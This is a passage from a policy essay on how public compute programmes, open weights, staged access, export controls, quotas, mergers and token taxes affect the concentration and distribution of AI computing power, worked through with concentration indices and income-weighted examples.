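Singh's interviewees disagree about who should get priority. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, thinks first come, first served favours institutions whose staff know how to write proposals. He would give researchers in safety and Indian languages a basic allocation with little paperwork, and let start-ups earn more compute by showing results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would concentrate the chips on a few deserving organisations, because returns to scale are so large in frontier models.

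Balaji's argument is right about minimum scale but weaker about the frontier. Sarvam's allocation was a quarter of what Meta used for one model in 2024, and even all of India's subsidised chips would not match a leading American laboratory's fleet. Concentrating chips makes sense if a useful product, such as a good model for Indian languages, needs 4,000 chips and cannot be made with 400. The panel should have to name that product.

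These users may need better data or more reliable service more than they need chips. Subbarao notes that nearly half of the mission's budget goes to compute and only a small part to datasets, and he complains of past downtime at AIRAWAT, an Indian AI supercomputer. If so, an index of access can improve without the research improving.

### Queues in Europe, and two American programmes

The European programme, run by a public body called the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), has a different route for each size of request. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists 19 centres that offer free compute and support to small firms and start-ups. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a "Playground" for beginners, a "Fast Lane" for small firms with medium-sized requests, and a large-scale route for more than 50,000 GPU hours. Playground applicants get a decision within two working days, first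 come, first served.

Allocating compute first come, first served gives all the weight to speed. This does little harm when awards are small and capacity is plentiful, because a careful assessment might cost more than the compute, but it works badly when many people apply at once. The Spanish supercomputing centre CESGA reports that a European call for small firms working on generative AI closed in less than 24 hours, after reaching its limit of 250 proposals. Experts would then judge those proposals, but a firm that heard about the call on the second day had zero weight because it could no longer apply.

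EuroHPC's records give only a rough idea of who benefits. EuroHPC JU (2026) reports in slides that it has awarded 145 million node hours on its supercomputers to 2,334 projects since December 2021. A node usually has several chips, and the total includes work unrelated to AI. The average is about 62,000 node hours per project, but this doesn't show whether the time was spread evenly or went mostly to a few projects.

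EuroHPC also plans to buy computing time at much larger private or public "AI Gigafactories" (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). The contract terms will determine how much its users depend on the operators.

The American programme has a similar structure. The National Science Foundation (NSF) says its pilot has supported over 800 research projects since 2024 and has more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies. The partners keep their chips and may gain future customers. Bruch (2026) reports that the NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre to run the portal and support users.

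California's CalCompute has a legal framework but no chips yet. The relevant section of the California Government Code takes effect only once the legislature provides money, and StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the budget left out this funding in May. An independent group then formed a consortium with the state's approval. The law had specified a consortium of 14 members, including three from labour organisations and three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. This membership would have given people other than researchers a say in the allocation rule before anyone applied.

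The consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, is meant to show which institutions and communities in California have computing capacity and which still need it. A Gini coefficient or a count of excluded organisations requires a fixed population like this, and none of the larger programmes seems to have published one. The state has also negotiated a 50 percent discount on Anthropic's Claude for its agencies. The discount gives officials access to a model much sooner than CalCompute could, but no control over it.

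### Does public compute reach people who are worse off?

The best evidence of benefit comes from Isambard-AI, but its operator, the University of Bristol, selected the examples. The university describes ten projects, on subjects from heart disease to lameness in cows, as work that the teams could not have done anywhere else. That is doubtful for at least one project, a study showing that about 250 malicious documents can corrupt a language model. Anthropic collaborated on that study, and it used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

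Every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. This shows that people want free compute, but not what they would have done without it. The British lottery could provide better evidence because it chooses at random between similar projects in the middle tier. UKRI could compare what winners and losers achieve over the next few years. The difference would be a good estimate of what an award adds for projects of that quality, but a poor guide to what it would add for applicants whom reviewers rejected outright.

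Income weights are unlikely to favour the direct recipients, since most academics and founders earn more than the median. The programme does well under these weights only if enough of the benefit reaches poorer people. Suppose part of the benefit goes to people on half the median income, with a weight of 2.64, and the rest to people on twice the median, with a weight of 0.38. The weighted total exceeds the unweighted total if the poorer group gets more than about 27 percent of the benefit. A cheap dementia test might meet that condition, but better forecasts for investors probably would not.

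Programmes that widen access look better under a sufficiency rule, which counts the research groups below a threshold of compute. If a useful experiment takes 10,000 GPU hours, each Gateway award to a newcomer lifts one group over that threshold and reduces the count by one. Adding the same hours to an award of a million would not change the count.

### Sharing between countries

The full report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) identifies three motives for sharing AI internationally: growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the interests of the states that lead in AI. Each motive needs a different measure of success.

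Growth is the easiest motive to express with income weights. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and on current trends about 590 million still will in 2030. With a reference income of $40,000 and an elasticity of 1.4, a dollar to somebody with an income of $2,000 counts about 66 times as much as a dollar to somebody at the reference income. Suppose a donor can give either $100 in cash to the poorer person or $100 of cloud credit to a founder in the same country who earns $40,000. The credit does at least as much weighted good as the cash only if the founder's work also provides roughly $98.50 or more of benefit to people with incomes of $2,000, who may never use the compute themselves.

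Programmes could distribute cash from the proceeds of AI. In their summary of the report, Clare and colleagues mention companies that promise to give away profits above a threshold, and an "AI Growth Bond" that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Programmes could also share access to models, for instance by charging less in poorer countries. Either approach could raise incomes without changing any index of compute.

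Self-determination depends on what a country could still do if its supplier withdrew, so the choice between local chips and remote access matters. Suppose a ministry can afford 1,000 chips. If local users keep them busy 30 percent of the time, the country gets 2.6 million chip-hours a year. If the same money buys the use of 1,000 chips in a foreign pool that is busy 80 percent of the time, it gets 7 million. Remote access then provides more expected compute unless the chance of losing it for the year is above 62.5 percent.

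So expected hours can justify local chips only if local demand is high or foreign suppliers are very unreliable. The main argument for them is that they make a country less vulnerable to threats to withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to pressure recipients, and a government might give way on an unrelated treaty to avoid being cut off. Local chips reduce this dependence on foreign suppliers but do not end it.

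For the donor, remote access is safer than shipping chips, because it can suspend a remote user who appears to be building a weapon but cannot easily recover chips it has shipped. The same power to withdraw access makes the recipient dependent on the donor, and no contract can fully remove that dependence while keeping the safeguard. Requiring an independent body to approve any suspension, on grounds agreed in advance, would at least limit the donor's use of this power for other purposes.

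A donor with geopolitical motives may choose allies over poorer countries. If an ally would get $10 of benefit from each chip-hour and a poorer country $30, choosing the ally implies that the donor gives at least three times as much weight to benefits for the ally's citizens, or that the donor gets a benefit the calculation leaves out. It is more honest to list that benefit separately. For example, making access conditional on following safety standards may reduce risks for everyone, including the donor.

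Dennis and colleagues suggest that basic digital infrastructure and applications for poorer countries carry little security risk, and that donors with development goals could start on them immediately. Such projects also address an earlier obstacle, since people without electricity or an internet connection cannot use even a free model.

### Open weights as an access policy

Publishing a model's weights removes the need for an allocation rule, because anyone may download them. In practice, who can use them depends on who has the compute and skill to do so.

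A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice 16, because servers usually have eight chips each. Compressing the parameters to half a byte would let the model fit on one server, usually with some loss of quality. Retraining all the parameters with standard methods takes around 16 bytes per parameter, which means at least 200 H100s, although methods that adjust only a small part of the model need less memory.

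At India's subsidised price, 16 chips would cost 9.1 million rupees a year, or roughly $100,000. A university could pay that, but most individuals and small charities could not. They can instead pay a cloud company for each use of the model. One of Singh's interviewees also complained that a seven-day cap on leases makes it risky to adapt models on India's subsidised chips.

Open weights and public compute therefore help most in combination. Several of the Indian companies Singh describes adapt existing open models because training their own would be too expensive. In one British project, adapting the Nvidia weather model took 384 GPU hours, whereas a team at University College London has used more than half a million to build language models for Welsh, Irish and other languages from scratch. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a newcomer with a Gateway award can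 only attempt to adapt an existing model, not build one from scratch.

Publishing a model's weights does not change any index of chip ownership. It shortens the lag between open and closed models only if the new model is better than existing open ones. An HHI of model suppliers, based on what customers use, would fall if customers moved away from the largest provider. Clare and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads of open models across more than 150 countries, but download counts do not show whether anyone ran the models or who benefited.

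The release is free, and it does well under income weights when competition makes services cheaper for poorer people. The direct gains go first to organisations that already have chips and engineers. A prioritarian might still support the release, because one person's copy takes nothing from anybody else, so the poor need not lose when the rich gain more. But people can lose if the gain is an advantage over them, as with the better AI lawyer, or if somebody uses the model to cause harm, since an open release cannot exclude dangerous users.

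### Staged access and the people it leaves out

Staged access gives the developer that power of exclusion. The usual argument for giving defenders access first is that it gives them time to fix software flaws. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can look for the flaw while all the hospitals are exposed. If the program's maker gets the model first, the maker can write a patch before attackers find the flaw.

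The right recipient in this case may be a rich company. One hospital could use the model to protect itself, while the maker can protect all 1,000 hospitals. Income weights applied to the recipients would rank the maker last, but applied to the patients they could rank it first. An index of who holds the capability would show extreme concentration whichever of them received access, so counting the people each recipient protects would be more useful.

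But a patch helps only those who install it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hospitals install it in the four months before open models catch up, and an attack on any unpatched hospital would do £1 million of harm. Suppose too that the 200 unpatched hospitals serve people on half the median income, while the rest serve people on the median. Without staged access, attacks on all 1,000 would do £1 billion of harm, or £1,328 million if harm to the poorer patients is given a weight of 2.64. Staged access prevents 80 percent of the unweighted harm but only 60 percent of the weighted harm.

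It could even make matters worse for the hospitals left out, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixed. A developer that took distribution seriously would therefore combine early access with help for hospitals that are slow to install patches. After weighting, protecting 100 of the remaining hospitals would be worth as much as protecting 264 of the others.

The choice of recipients also affects competition and control. A security company with early access can offer customers protection that its rivals cannot, and a developer may be tempted to favour its best customers. Access makes defenders safer, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer, which can usually withdraw it. Favouritism would be easier to detect if the developer published its selection criteria and allowed appeals to someone outside the company.

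Independent researchers also need to be among the early recipients. California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that CalCompute give them enough computing power to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. To test a restricted model, they would also need the developer's permission or a law requiring the developer to grant it.

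## What do limits on concentration change, and for whom?

A cap on the largest holder's share of chips guarantees a ceiling on the HHI. If no holder may have a share above $c$, then

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2 \leq c\sum_i s_i = c$$

Capping each company's share of compute at 25 percent keeps the HHI at or below 2,500 on a scale up to 10,000. It does not ensure that people without compute get any. Four companies with 25 percent each would comply, but the Gini coefficient across a thousand organisations would be 0.996.

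### Caps on countries

The most detailed compute cap so far applied to countries rather than companies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the framework's three groups of countries, and Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* gives the size of the middle group.

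| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 19 destinations, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Germany | Exports generally unrestricted |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including India, Brazil and Israel | Licences up to a national cap |
| Embargoed | 25 destinations, including China | Exports effectively prohibited |

The framework measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP by default, or about 50,000 H100s, and up to twice as much if its government made security commitments to the United States. Licence applications above the cap would be denied. The caps covered 2025 through 2027.

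Fifty thousand H100s are only 0.3 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, but few of the 120 countries planned to buy that many. The cap would have mattered to those that did. India's subsidised programme alone has 38,231 chips, about three quarters of the default allocation if each counts as an H100.

The default was also the same for every country regardless of population, so it allowed about 34 chips per million inhabitants in India and 100,000 per million in a country of half a million people. If both used their full allocations, they would be equal on an index that counts countries equally but very unequal on one that counts inhabitants equally.

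The reasons for the cap were strategic. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) explains that data centres tend to be built where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and that these places may not be reliably aligned with the United States or insulated from China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

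A country cap can lower concentration among the countries it covers while raising it worldwide. In this invented case, country A may hold no more than 10 units, and the chips it would have bought go to the leading country.

| Holder | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | 60 | 70 |
| Ally | 10 | 10 |
| Country A | 20 | 10 |
| Country B | 5 | 5 |
| Country C | 5 | 5 |
| HHI, capped countries only | 5,000 | 3,750 |
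| HHI, all countries | 4,150 | 5,150 |

Countries B and C gain nothing, although they now look much more equal to A.

Within a capped country, the framework would have treated foreign and local companies differently. Companies that passed a security review would have received their own allocations, separate from the host country's cap, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. So an approved American cloud company could have kept building in Malaysia after unapproved Malaysian companies had used up the national cap. Malaysians could still have rented compute, but from a foreign owner. Firms from the middle group could also have applied for approval, but the largest cloud companies were best placed to meet the security requirements.

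Nvidia, Oracle and seven Republican senators argued that the framework would lead foreign buyers to turn to Chinese suppliers. If country A had replaced its lost chips that way, its total would not have fallen, and the cap would mainly have cost American companies sales. How likely that was depends on how many good chips Chinese makers could spare, which the critics did not establish. An Oracle executive complained that the rule put Israel and Yemen in the same group. Income weights would distinguish them by counting a dollar lost in Yemen far more than a dollar lost in Israel, but a country that was never going to buy 50,000 chips would have lost very little.

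The framework never took effect in practice because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Swanson's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS said the framework burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended partners by giving them "second-tier" status. The framework was not formally rescinded until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The estimates of the caps' effects are therefore all forecasts.

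### What replaced the country caps

The first replacement was a relative cap. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS began considering licences in January 2026 for sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100, and similar chips. The exporter must certify that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American users. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip. Unlike a fixed cap, this limit rises with American purchases. But once American buyers move to a better chip, the allowance for the old one stops growing, so China can fall further behind while the ratio stays the same.

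The day after BIS released the rule, the president imposed a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), chips for the American supply chain are exempt. To the extent that foreign buyers pay the tariff, it makes compute more expensive for other countries but not for the United States, which already has the most.

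A draft rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in early 2026 would have gone further. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but required operators of clusters of 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure. Earlier licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) reportedly required a dollar invested in the United States for every dollar invested at home. If all foreign growth came with an equal amount of American growth, the American share could fall from 75 percent towards 50, but not below 50.

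The November 2026 rule limits the use of chips, so an index of ownership would not capture its effect. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies had been renting chips in other countries, including in Southeast Asia, and that controls on physical shipments did not clearly cover this. BIS (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop such rentals from circumventing existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

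The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that they might be diverted from there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, with an exception for preapproved companies. About 40 countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The headquarters exemption lets an American cloud company in Brazil import chips more easily than its Brazilian competitor, which may raise concentration among companies even if the number of chips in Brazil stays the same.

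### Quotas on companies, and the precedent of radio spectrum

A quota on one company's compute is still only an idea. *LLM Harms* reports that some antitrust scholars have borrowed it from telecoms. The American precedent dates from 1994, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred any company from holding more than 45 of the 180 megahertz then available for mobile phone services in an area. This 25 percent cap meant that at least four companies had to share the spectrum. If an investor owned 20 percent or more of a licence holder, the whole licence generally counted against the investor's own limit, which made it harder to evade the cap through partly owned companies.

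The FCC raised the limit to 55 megahertz in rural areas in 1999. In 2001 it extended that limit to the whole country and decided to abolish it from 2003. It concluded that competition had become strong enough, that a rigid limit could keep companies from getting spectrum they needed for new services, and that it could judge each deal on its local facts. The FCC later adopted a "screen" of roughly a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. If a deal would put a company above the screen, the FCC reviews it more closely but does not automatically refuse it.

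Case-by-case review can allow a harmless deal that a cap would block, but the regulator has to prove its case against each deal it wants to stop. A cap is easier to apply, and it covers growth by any route. The company in the earlier example that bought twenty newcomers one at a time stayed below every merger threshold. A 35 percent limit on its total holdings would have stopped it halfway.

The spectrum cap's effect on prices is hard to isolate because the cap applied nationwide and calls were getting cheaper both before and after the FCC removed it. Research on the number of operators is more informative. In *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (2018), Genakos, Valletti and Verboven studied 33 countries from 2002 to 2014. They estimated that going from four equal operators to three would raise customers' bills by about 16 percent and each operator's investment by about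 19 percent, with no clear effect on total investment. If a cap keeps a fourth operator in the market, customers probably pay less, though each network may invest less. Income weights strengthen the case for the cap when poorer households spend about as much on their phones as richer ones.

A quota is harder to run for compute than for spectrum. The amount of spectrum is fixed, so whatever one company is barred from holding is available to another. Manufacturers make chips to order, so a quota may lead them to make fewer. The regulator also knows who holds spectrum, but there is no register of who owns chips. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google's share of all the compute sold by the end of 2025 is 21 to 29 percent. A regulator with only those figures could not tell whether Google had exceeded a 25 percent cap.

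A quota could instead be a fixed number of chips, but it would soon be out of date. Five million H100-equivalents were 31 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025. If world compute tripled each year, they would be about 10 percent after one year and 3.5 percent after two.

The effect of a cap also depends on who buys the chips. If a company with 25 percent of the chips had to reduce its share to 20 percent, the HHI would fall by about 225 points if many very small holders bought the surplus, but only by 50 if a company with 15 percent bought it all. The capped company could also sell the chips to an investment fund and rent them back. The ownership index would then fall, but the company would use as much compute as before. A useful quota would therefore need to count long leases as holdings, much as the FCC did with large stakes.

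### Mergers, stakes and equal terms

Competition law already applies to AI companies, but merger control applies only to mergers. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) describes deals in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying it. Microsoft paid $650 million for such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion one with the chip designer Groq in December 2025. American authorities are investigating some of these deals. The start-up remains a legally separate company with its own market share, so the HHI does not rise until its customers leave.

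A similar problem arises when Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in AI laboratories, which spend much of the money on those companies' clouds. Drawing on a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, Sharma (2026) argues in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that these investments tie the most promising laboratories to the companies they might otherwise displace and make it harder for other cloud providers to compete. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to the company's reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

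The ordinary HHI treats a company and a rival it partly owns as fully separate. Economists have a modified version for this case, which Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop set out in 2000. If company A has a passive stake $\beta$ in rival B, the index rises by

$$\Delta = \beta \, s_A s_B$$

because A now loses part of any profit it takes from B. If a cloud company with 30 percent of model sales owns 15 percent of a laboratory with 20 percent, the modified index is 0.15 × 30 × 20 = 90 points above the ordinary one. Selling the stake removes those 90 points. A full merger would have added 1,200.

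Sharma wants authorities to make the companies sell these holdings, partly so that one failure would not spread through the whole network. But a laboratory that loses its richest investor may lose the capital it needs to compete. The case for forced sales is stronger when other investors are ready to buy and weaker in a downturn.

Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or oligopolists build future AI applications. A duty to serve rivals on equal terms would limit that control without reallocating any chips. In Kim and colleagues' dimensions of power, this would count as making it easier to refuse one supplier's demands.

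A duty on cloud companies to charge rival laboratories the same price as their own would achieve little by itself. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and the company charges both laboratories $3, the rival pays the full $3, but the company as a whole still pays only $2 for its own laboratory's use. An effective duty would also have to cover quality of service, such as who gets the newest chips first, and might require the company to run its laboratory as a separate business.

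### If the boom ends

An AI downturn could concentrate the industry faster than any of these measures could disperse it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals in a bust like the railroad busts, unless regulators act first. The argument depends on which companies can survive a few years of losses. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points to the large technology companies' financial resources, and Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) notes that cloud companies can profit whichever model a customer chooses.

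A bust might not happen. Asad Ramzanali, who wrote a report on policy after an AI crash, told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that he could be wrong about how quickly paying businesses adopt AI. A bust would also hurt the cloud companies, which have invested billions in the laboratories and whose data centres would be worth less if demand fell. Cheap second-hand chips would help organisations that cannot afford chips now. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* is less optimistic that the benefits would spread as they did after past booms, though it identifies open-weights models as a possible source of later innovation.

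Suppose a cloud company with 8 percent of a country's chips goes bankrupt. If the largest owner, with 30 percent, buys the chips, the HHI rises by 480 points. If sixteen organisations without chips buy half a percent each, the HHI falls by 60. The same chips remain in use either way. But in a bust the largest owner may be the only bidder with cash, and American and European authorities can allow a harmful merger if the target would otherwise close and no better buyer exists. To get the second outcome, a government would need to set aside money before the crash for a public programme or for loans to small buyers. Ramzanali also wants lawmakers to prepare now, because policies written during a crisis tend to be hasty and insufficient.

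### Taxing tokens

A tax can redistribute some of the money made from chips while leaving the chips where they are. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, not the country that hosts the chips, so a country with no data centres could still raise revenue.

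Cloud companies would check the bills, because a laboratory could misreport its token counts. They would first audit from outside the model, then apply a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the model's inner workings only if both failed. This would give cloud companies detailed knowledge of their customers' business. A company that is both cloud provider and laboratory would be auditing itself.

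A uniform tax would hardly change the HHI of model sales, since it falls on every provider at the same rate. Its distributive effect depends on who pays and who gets the revenue. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One earns twice the median income and spends $300 million a year on AI services, and the other earns half the median and spends $100 million. If customers bear the whole tax and do not change their use, a 10 percent rate raises $40 million. Sharing the revenue equally leaves the richer group $10 million worse off and the poorer group $10 million better off. The unweighted sum is zero, but with weights of 0.38 for the richer group and 2.64 for the poorer, the tax produces a gain of $22.6 million, less the cost of running it. If the government spent the money on something that helped neither group, the weighted loss would be about $38 million.

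The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. But a company that replaces its accountants with AI is using tokens to produce something else, so it seems the company would not pay, even though such job losses are the main reason they give for the tax. People who run an open model on their own chips would also avoid the tax, which favours large companies over students. And since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, a tax on the bill would cost speakers of those languages more. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the language and self-hosting problems, and present the tax as a research agenda rather than a finished design.

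Some researchers would tax computation itself, whether or not anyone buys the result. Irwin and colleagues think this carries a higher risk to innovation. But the tax would apply to training as well as use, so someone worried about the size of frontier models might prefer it.

### One project or one alliance

Governments could also pool frontier development in a single international project. This would spread votes while concentrating capability. With five equal members, the HHI of votes would be 2,000, but the HHI of frontier projects would be 10,000.

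Whether that is safer than one national project depends on whether the members can enforce the votes. Suppose each of the five governments has a 5 percent chance, independently of the rest, of wanting to use the project to dominate others, and that doing so takes three votes. The chance that at least three want it is about 0.1 percent. But if the government that hosts the computers could seize them, the chance is at least the 5 percent it would be if that government owned the project outright. Voting rules therefore protect the members only if no member can run the system alone, for instance because the chips are in several countries or need keys that different governments hold.

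An alliance is a less drastic form of pooling. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, want democracies to cooperate to keep most of the AI supply chain among them. They propose faster approval for data centres, mutual fast tracks for allied investment, and joint safety research. They say the aim is to shift relative progress, not to speed up construction overall. Each country would keep its own data centres, so the proposal would spread compute among the members while concentrating it in the alliance as a whole.

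The index depends on the unit. Estimates put the American share of advanced compute at about 75 percent and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. With China at 15 percent, suppose the coalition changed the shares as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 70% |
| European Union | 5% | 13% |
| China | 15% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 5% |
| HHI, United States and European Union separate | 5,875 | 5,213 |
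| HHI, United States and European Union as one bloc | 6,625 | 7,033 |

The HHI figures leave out the last 5 percent, which would add at most 25 points. Someone who worries that Europe depends on the United States would see an improvement of 662 points, while someone in a country outside the alliance would see a single bloc with more of the world's compute than before.

Most of this plan's direct gains go to people in rich countries, so income weights do not favour it and its supporters have to rely on the catastrophe term. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian governments would use AI for repression and military dominance, and that these governments' habit of hiding failures makes catastrophic accidents more likely. The argument is plausible, but they do not put a probability on it. Their model also complicates the choice of partners, because it finds that data centres get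 built fastest in the UAE, which is not a democracy, and slowest in democratic Germany.

### Which index moves, and which weights help

The judgements in this table apply the published indices and weights to each instrument. They assume that the instrument works as intended.

| Instrument | Index most likely to move | Does well if the comparison | Does badly if the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap | HHI between countries, often upwards | Includes a large catastrophe term for misuse abroad | Weights gains and losses worldwide by income |
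| Limit on remote use | Use of compute by country | Gives priority to security | Gives equal weight to users in restricted countries |
| Company quota | Largest share and HHI of holdings | Penalises dominance, or favours customers over shareholders | Uses the plain sum, if scale matters |
| Merger control | HHI of sales | Weights by income, if lower prices reach poorer customers | Counts only people who cannot afford the service at any likely price |
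| Sale of stakes | Modified HHI | Penalises dependence between rivals | Puts most weight on investment in new models |
| Equal-terms duty | Cost of refusing a supplier | Counts domination separately | Counts only changes in holdings |
| Token tax | Distribution of income, not of chips | Weights by income, and the revenue goes to poorer people | Uses the plain sum, if the tax reduces useful activity |
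| International project | HHI of projects up, HHI of votes down | Puts misuse by many holders first | Puts seizure by the host first |
| Allied coalition | HHI by bloc, upwards | Expects less danger from democracies | Weights by income, or gives priority to countries left out |

### What limits cost

The usual objection to breaking up large holdings is that scale saves money. Suppose that every doubling of a company's size cuts the cost of an hour of compute by 10 percent, and that a monopolist provides an hour for $1.00 and charges $1.50. A quota that splits the monopolist into four raises the cost to about $1.23. If competition then holds the profit margin to a tenth of the cost, the price is $1.36. Customers gain 14 cents an hour and owners lose 37, so the unweighted sum is a loss of 23 cents. With customers on half the median income and owners on twice the median, the weighted sum is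 a gain of about 23 cents. But if the split raised the cost above $1.36, customers would pay more than the monopolist charged, and the quota would be a net loss under any weights.

Defenders of limits can reply that much of the advantage of scale comes from the size of each data centre rather than the size of the company, so four companies can each run one large data centre as cheaply as one company can run four. This does not hold for the largest training runs, which may need more chips than any company under the quota could own. Allowing companies to rent chips from one another for such runs would reduce this problem but would also weaken the quota.

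Companies can evade limits by splitting themselves up, at least on paper. The AI Diffusion Framework let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*). That is about 1,700 H100s, and the White House said such orders would not count against the national cap. Thirty recipients in one country could therefore have imported 51,000 chips in one year, more than the default national cap for three years. The rule of November 2026 is stricter because it adds up the capacity of data centres that operate as one pooled resource. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. Those chips could serve many customers but would be of little use for training one large model, so the loophole matters less if the concern is frontier training.

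Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay to a 100-megawatt American data centre costs its owner about $543 million over the centre's lifetime, or 5.5 percent of the centre's value. Society may lose less than the owner, because some customers will go to competitors that the limit does not affect, or more if the delay holds back a medical discovery.

People who fear the most capable models may count slower progress as a benefit, but a cap on shares is a poor way to get it. It slows the leader without limiting the total, and several companies of similar size may race harder than one with a comfortable lead. A cap on the size of any single training run would address that fear more directly, and would apply to small and large laboratories alike.

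## How would a full comparison of policies run?

Suppose a government can adopt one of three policies. A subsidy would help the leading AI firms build more computing capacity. An access programme would buy chips for twenty organisations that have none. A cap would make the largest owner sell a quarter of its chips to small buyers. The numbers for these policies are invented.

The country has two groups of equal size, with incomes of $60,000 and $15,000 per person. The reference income is $30,000. Benefits are in millions of dollars over ten years, after discounting and subtracting each group's taxes or lost profits. The five owners from the earlier example hold the chips at the start, and the HHI is 2,650.

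### Three policies and three winners

| Policy | HHI afterwards | Richer group | Poorer group | Unweighted total | Total at η = 1.4 | Change in probability of catastrophe | Total with catastrophe term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 3,026 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 64.3 | +0.2 points | 44.3 |
| Access programme | 2,194 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 116.9 | +0.4 points | 76.9 |
| Cap | 1,955 | −20 | 15 | −5 | 32.0 | −0.6 points | 92.0 |

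The subsidy has the highest unweighted total. With an elasticity of 1.4, the standard formula gives the richer group a weight of 0.379 and the poorer group a weight of 2.639. The access programme then has the highest weighted total, at 30 × 0.379 + 40 × 2.639 = 116.9.

The last two columns add the catastrophe term. The catastrophe would be a loss of 10,000 in the same weighted units, so each percentage point of probability is worth 100 units. The access programme raises the probability of misuse by 0.5 points and lowers the probability of a seizure of power by 0.1, a net increase of 0.4 points, so it loses 40 units. The cap lowers the total probability by 0.6 points and gains 60 units, which is enough to rank it first.

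Choosing by the HHI alone would have led to the cap from the start, because the HHI falls furthest under the cap. That is a poor reason to choose it, since the HHI would do so whether or not anyone benefits, and without the catastrophe term the cap comes last on both totals.

The size of the catastrophe also depends on whose losses count. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's current appraisal guide, limits appraisals to effects on UK residents, with exceptions such as foreign aid. If a country followed this rule and only a hundredth of the loss fell on its own residents, the catastrophe term would almost disappear and the access programme would win with 116.5. Leaving foreigners out gives them a weight of zero, which affects this comparison more than any plausible choice of η.

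### Checking the benefits

The access programme's lead over the subsidy depends on the poorer group gaining 40. If that group gained only 20, the two policies would be level at about 64 before the catastrophe term.

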